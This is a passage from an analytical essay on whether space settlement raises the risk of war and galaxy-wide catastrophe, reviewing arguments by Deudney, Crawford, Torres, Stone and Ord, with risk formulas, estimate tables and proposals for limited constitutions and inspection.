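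The same review questions whether theories about states on Earth apply in space, because planets move relative to each other. The distance between Earth and Mars varies more than sevenfold, whereas France and Germany always share a border. The review also argues that danger does not reliably produce tyranny, since North and South Korea faced similar threats and developed very differently. But authoritarian rulers governed South Korea for much of the period before 1987 and used the threat from the North to justify repression. This suggests that danger can help authoritarian rulers even if it does not always lead to tyranny.

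Roy (2020), in a review of *Dark Skies*, reverses the fifth step. He imagines a world government like North Korea's, with no outside enemy to restrain or remove it, and suggests that settlements on Mars or in the asteroid belt might do so. If a dominant power already ruled Earth, settlements could no longer cause the tyranny Deudney fears, though they might make it harsher. Roy also expects people to develop dangerous forms of AI and biotechnology whether or not anyone leaves Earth. But he admits he has no solution to the problem of one deranged person controlling an asteroid or a fast ship.

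### Crawford's federation

Crawford shares many of Deudney's fears. He thinks that if settlements remain ungoverned, a deliberate attempt to hit Earth with a large asteroid is almost certainly more likely in the next few centuries than a natural impact that destroys civilisation. His remedy is the federation of settlements described earlier. Earth would have no reason to arm against the federation's members, because they would not be foreign powers. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the federation would handle only what its members could not handle themselves.

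He expects this to happen gradually. The United Nations could first supervise space more closely, perhaps by giving the job to its defunct Trusteeship Council, and then set up a world space agency. A federal world government might develop over the next century or so, at about the same pace as space settlement.

Deudney considers such a federation impractical and points to failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford replies using a measure from Deudney's book, "effective distance", which is the time a message takes to travel between two places. A letter from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787, when Americans wrote their constitution, whereas a radio message reaches even Pluto in about five hours.

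But a government must enforce its decisions as well as announce them. In 1787 soldiers travelled almost as fast as letters, while troops sent to Mars would arrive months after the order. The federation would therefore need officials or machines at each settlement with enough force to make it comply. Crawford's comparison also works only within the solar system, since messages between stars take years.

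### Torres on trust between distant peoples

The philosopher Émile Torres set out the interstellar version of the argument in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. People on different planets would evolve differently, alter their own bodies and minds, and develop separate languages, religions and political systems. Eventually they might be unable to judge one another's intentions or even agree on whether the others could feel pain.

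Torres expects this to create a security dilemma, in which each side's defences look to the other like preparations for an attack. Both sides then arm, even if neither wants a war. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people escaped such situations by accepting a "Leviathan", a state strong enough to keep the peace. Torres thinks interstellar distances rule out a Leviathan. A call for help from the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away, would take 20 years to reach Earth, and police travelling at a quarter of light speed would take another 82 years to arrive.

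Deterrence might also fail. With billions of species, a victim might not know which one to retaliate against, and new weapons have often appeared before defences against them. Worry alone about a future attack might therefore lead a civilisation to strike first.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) restates the argument as numbered premises and finds that they show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. It also argues that isolation would make war less likely. Hobbes's cycle of violence requires scarce resources and a threatening rival who could take them, but colonies 200 light-years apart would share no resources and seldom communicate. *Space settlement and the time of perils* similarly argues that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight each other because they hardly interact.

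The astronomer Milan Ćirković accuses Torres of treating very different distances alike. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he calls delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires. He also rejects Torres's suggestion that someone might build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. He estimates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take energy equivalent to the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

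Torres's argument is strongest for communities that are too far apart to govern but close enough to threaten each other. Settlements around neighbouring stars could fit that description, if Millidge is right that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between stars than between galaxies. The argument is weaker for Mars, where settlers would be close enough to govern, and for distant galaxies, where people would have little reason to fight each other.

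### Stone's galaxy-wide dangers

Jordan Stone, who also wrote about the race for the Sun's energy, is more worried about disasters that could spread from star to star. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), he argues that a single community could start one by accident or on purpose, perhaps in order to end suffering on a vast scale. If *p* is the chance that one star system does so in a century, and *n* is the number of independent systems, then

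chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose *p* is one in a million. A thousand systems would then face a 0.1% chance of disaster each century, a million systems 63%, and ten million 99.995%. Extra centuries have the same effect as extra systems, so 100,000 systems would reach 99.995% after 100 centuries.

The formula is sound, but Stone's conclusion depends on whether such disasters are possible. He gives these guesses:

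| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it could end a galactic civilisation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Future engineering |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Speculative physics |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Speculative physics |
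| Changes to the laws of physics | 10% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | Politics and culture |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Future AI |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Whether aliens exist |

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its most stable state. A bubble of the more stable state would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way.

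If Stone's guesses for the six physics dangers were right and independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was both possible and able to end a galactic civilisation. Vacuum decay contributes most of this. In a note to the forum version of the essay, he says a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be more like 1%. Using 1% for all six reduces the combined chance to about 6%.

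In the comments there, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, pointed out that Stone's 50% figure for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it was possible in principle. The survey's estimate of the chance that anyone could trigger it was much lower. Finnveden also expected high-tech civilisations to be able to stop hostile machines before they spread too far.

The formula can also mislead when nobody knows *p*. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody can trigger vacuum decay, and a 1% chance that each system has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering it every century. The average chance per system is still one in a million per century. But a million systems would face about a 1% chance of disaster in a century, not the 63% the formula gives, because either they are all safe or disaster is almost certain. Stone's "almost inevitable" therefore applies only if at least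 one of the dangers is real.

### How many settlements would be safest?

Toby Ord, who commented on the same essay, combined the danger Stone described with the protection that dispersal gives against local disasters. In his illustrative model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation on every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so humanity ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one planet destroys them all.

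| Planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | about 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost none | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six planets, and it stays below the 10% risk for a single planet until there are about 105,000. On these numbers, a few refuges founded by dissenters would make humanity much safer. But Stone worries that the first interstellar settlement would found others, which would found more, until nobody could control how many there were.

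Some people might outrun even a galaxy-wide disaster. One reader suggested that probes flying apart at close to light speed could ensure that somebody always survived. Another replied that something travelling at light speed could still catch them, because two probes leaving in opposite directions at 70% of light speed separate at only 94% of it, as measured from either one. A vacuum-decay bubble would take 100,000 years to catch a ship flying at 99% of light speed with a 1,000-light-year lead. Only the expansion of the universe could put people permanently out of the bubble's reach, and that would take billions of years. A fast enough ship could stay ahead of slower dangers, such as hostile machines, until it stopped.

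### Stone's follow-up

Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, puts the chance that galaxy-wide dangers are real and deadly enough at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. He reasons that disaster becomes inevitable only if the communities in space are powerful, independent in their values and numerous. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger, but his options would affect dissenters very differently:

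| What to limit | How | Effect on dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cap each community's resources below what a disaster requires | They could live as they liked under the cap |
| Independence | Run every star system with the same AI, updated from one centre | They could leave Earth but not its ideas |
| Number | Send only machines to other stars, or let people spread only in virtual worlds | They could not found a settlement at all |

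A resource cap would suit dissenters best, but someone would have to enforce it. Stone considers an enforcer with more resources than anyone else, but admits that this would be "in deep tension with free will" and open to corruption. Neighbours could enforce the cap together, but a few who disliked it could pool their resources and break it. Stone does not choose a favourite, because he doesn't want to lock in any long-term goal.

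### The conflict with exit

All of these safeguards require somebody to have authority over everyone who leaves. In his 2025 essay, Stone wanted a system of government that nobody could overthrow or avoid, and that could detect and block every route to a galaxy-wide disaster. He admitted that it had "very authoritarian vibes", and people fleeing a dominant power would think it sounded much like that power.

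He also suggested that a later, faster mission could catch up with early settlers and invite them to join, though he disliked the idea. The settlers would find it hard to refuse a fleet that had just overtaken them.

None of these writers wants a tyranny. Deudney's preferred world government is a federal republic with checks on its power, and Stone wants people to stay free to choose their own goals. But a dominant power could quote them when refusing a launch licence or sending ships after a settlement. It could say, with some justification, that it was protecting humanity from people nobody could supervise.

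Deudney's advice to wait also assumes that government might improve in the meantime. If a regime could make its rule permanent, waiting several centuries might only give it time to prevent anyone from ever leaving Earth.

Ćirković thinks the case against dispersal would also justify repression on Earth. People here will grow more diverse too as they alter their bodies and minds, so if diversity leads to war, governments on Earth would have the same reason to suppress it. This only partly answers Torres, because his argument also depends on distance, and police on Earth are close enough to arrive in time.

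Whether a power accepted the same limits itself would be some evidence of its motives. If it ran machines at a million stars but banned one settlement of dissenters, the ban would barely change *n*. The power might reply that its machines all follow one policy and so count as a single actor. A shared policy could reduce the risk of a deliberate attack, but Ord points out that accidents could still happen at every site, however well coordinated.

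### Could limited rules allow both?

Ord has long favoured binding all settlements to a common constitution that would forbid them to attack one another, prepare advanced weapons for that purpose or seize new territory improperly. Settlers could otherwise choose their own laws, religion and economy. The ban on seizing territory would also protect them. Crawford's federation would go further by guaranteeing individual rights, which some founders would welcome and others would reject.

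Rules this narrow would be enough only if the worst dangers were hard to hide. If triggering vacuum decay took a star's worth of energy, for example, outsiders could use telescopes to watch for the necessary equipment. The Sun puts out about 30 billion billion times as much power as a settlement of a thousand people using 12 megawatts, so nobody would need to search the settlers' homes. But if a small laboratory could cause the disaster, inspectors would have to watch every laboratory.

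Inspectors would also need to be able to raise an alarm without having the power to run the settlement. Nuclear inspectors already visit reactors without governing the countries that own them. Stone's follow-up mentions an automated monitor that would delete everything irrelevant to a disaster and could do nothing but alert others. Settlers would have to trust its software, so they would need to be able to examine the software and keep the monitor disconnected from their air supply.

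Defenders would need enough of an advantage to survive if somebody broke the rules. Otherwise, fear would still give everyone a reason to strike first. The rules would also have to bind the strongest party, and nobody could make a dominant power obey them. Rival states would therefore have to agree on the rules, and give several parties the means to enforce them, before any one state became dominant. Even then, a state that later became dominant could keep inspecting the settlers but stop allowing inspections of its own sites.
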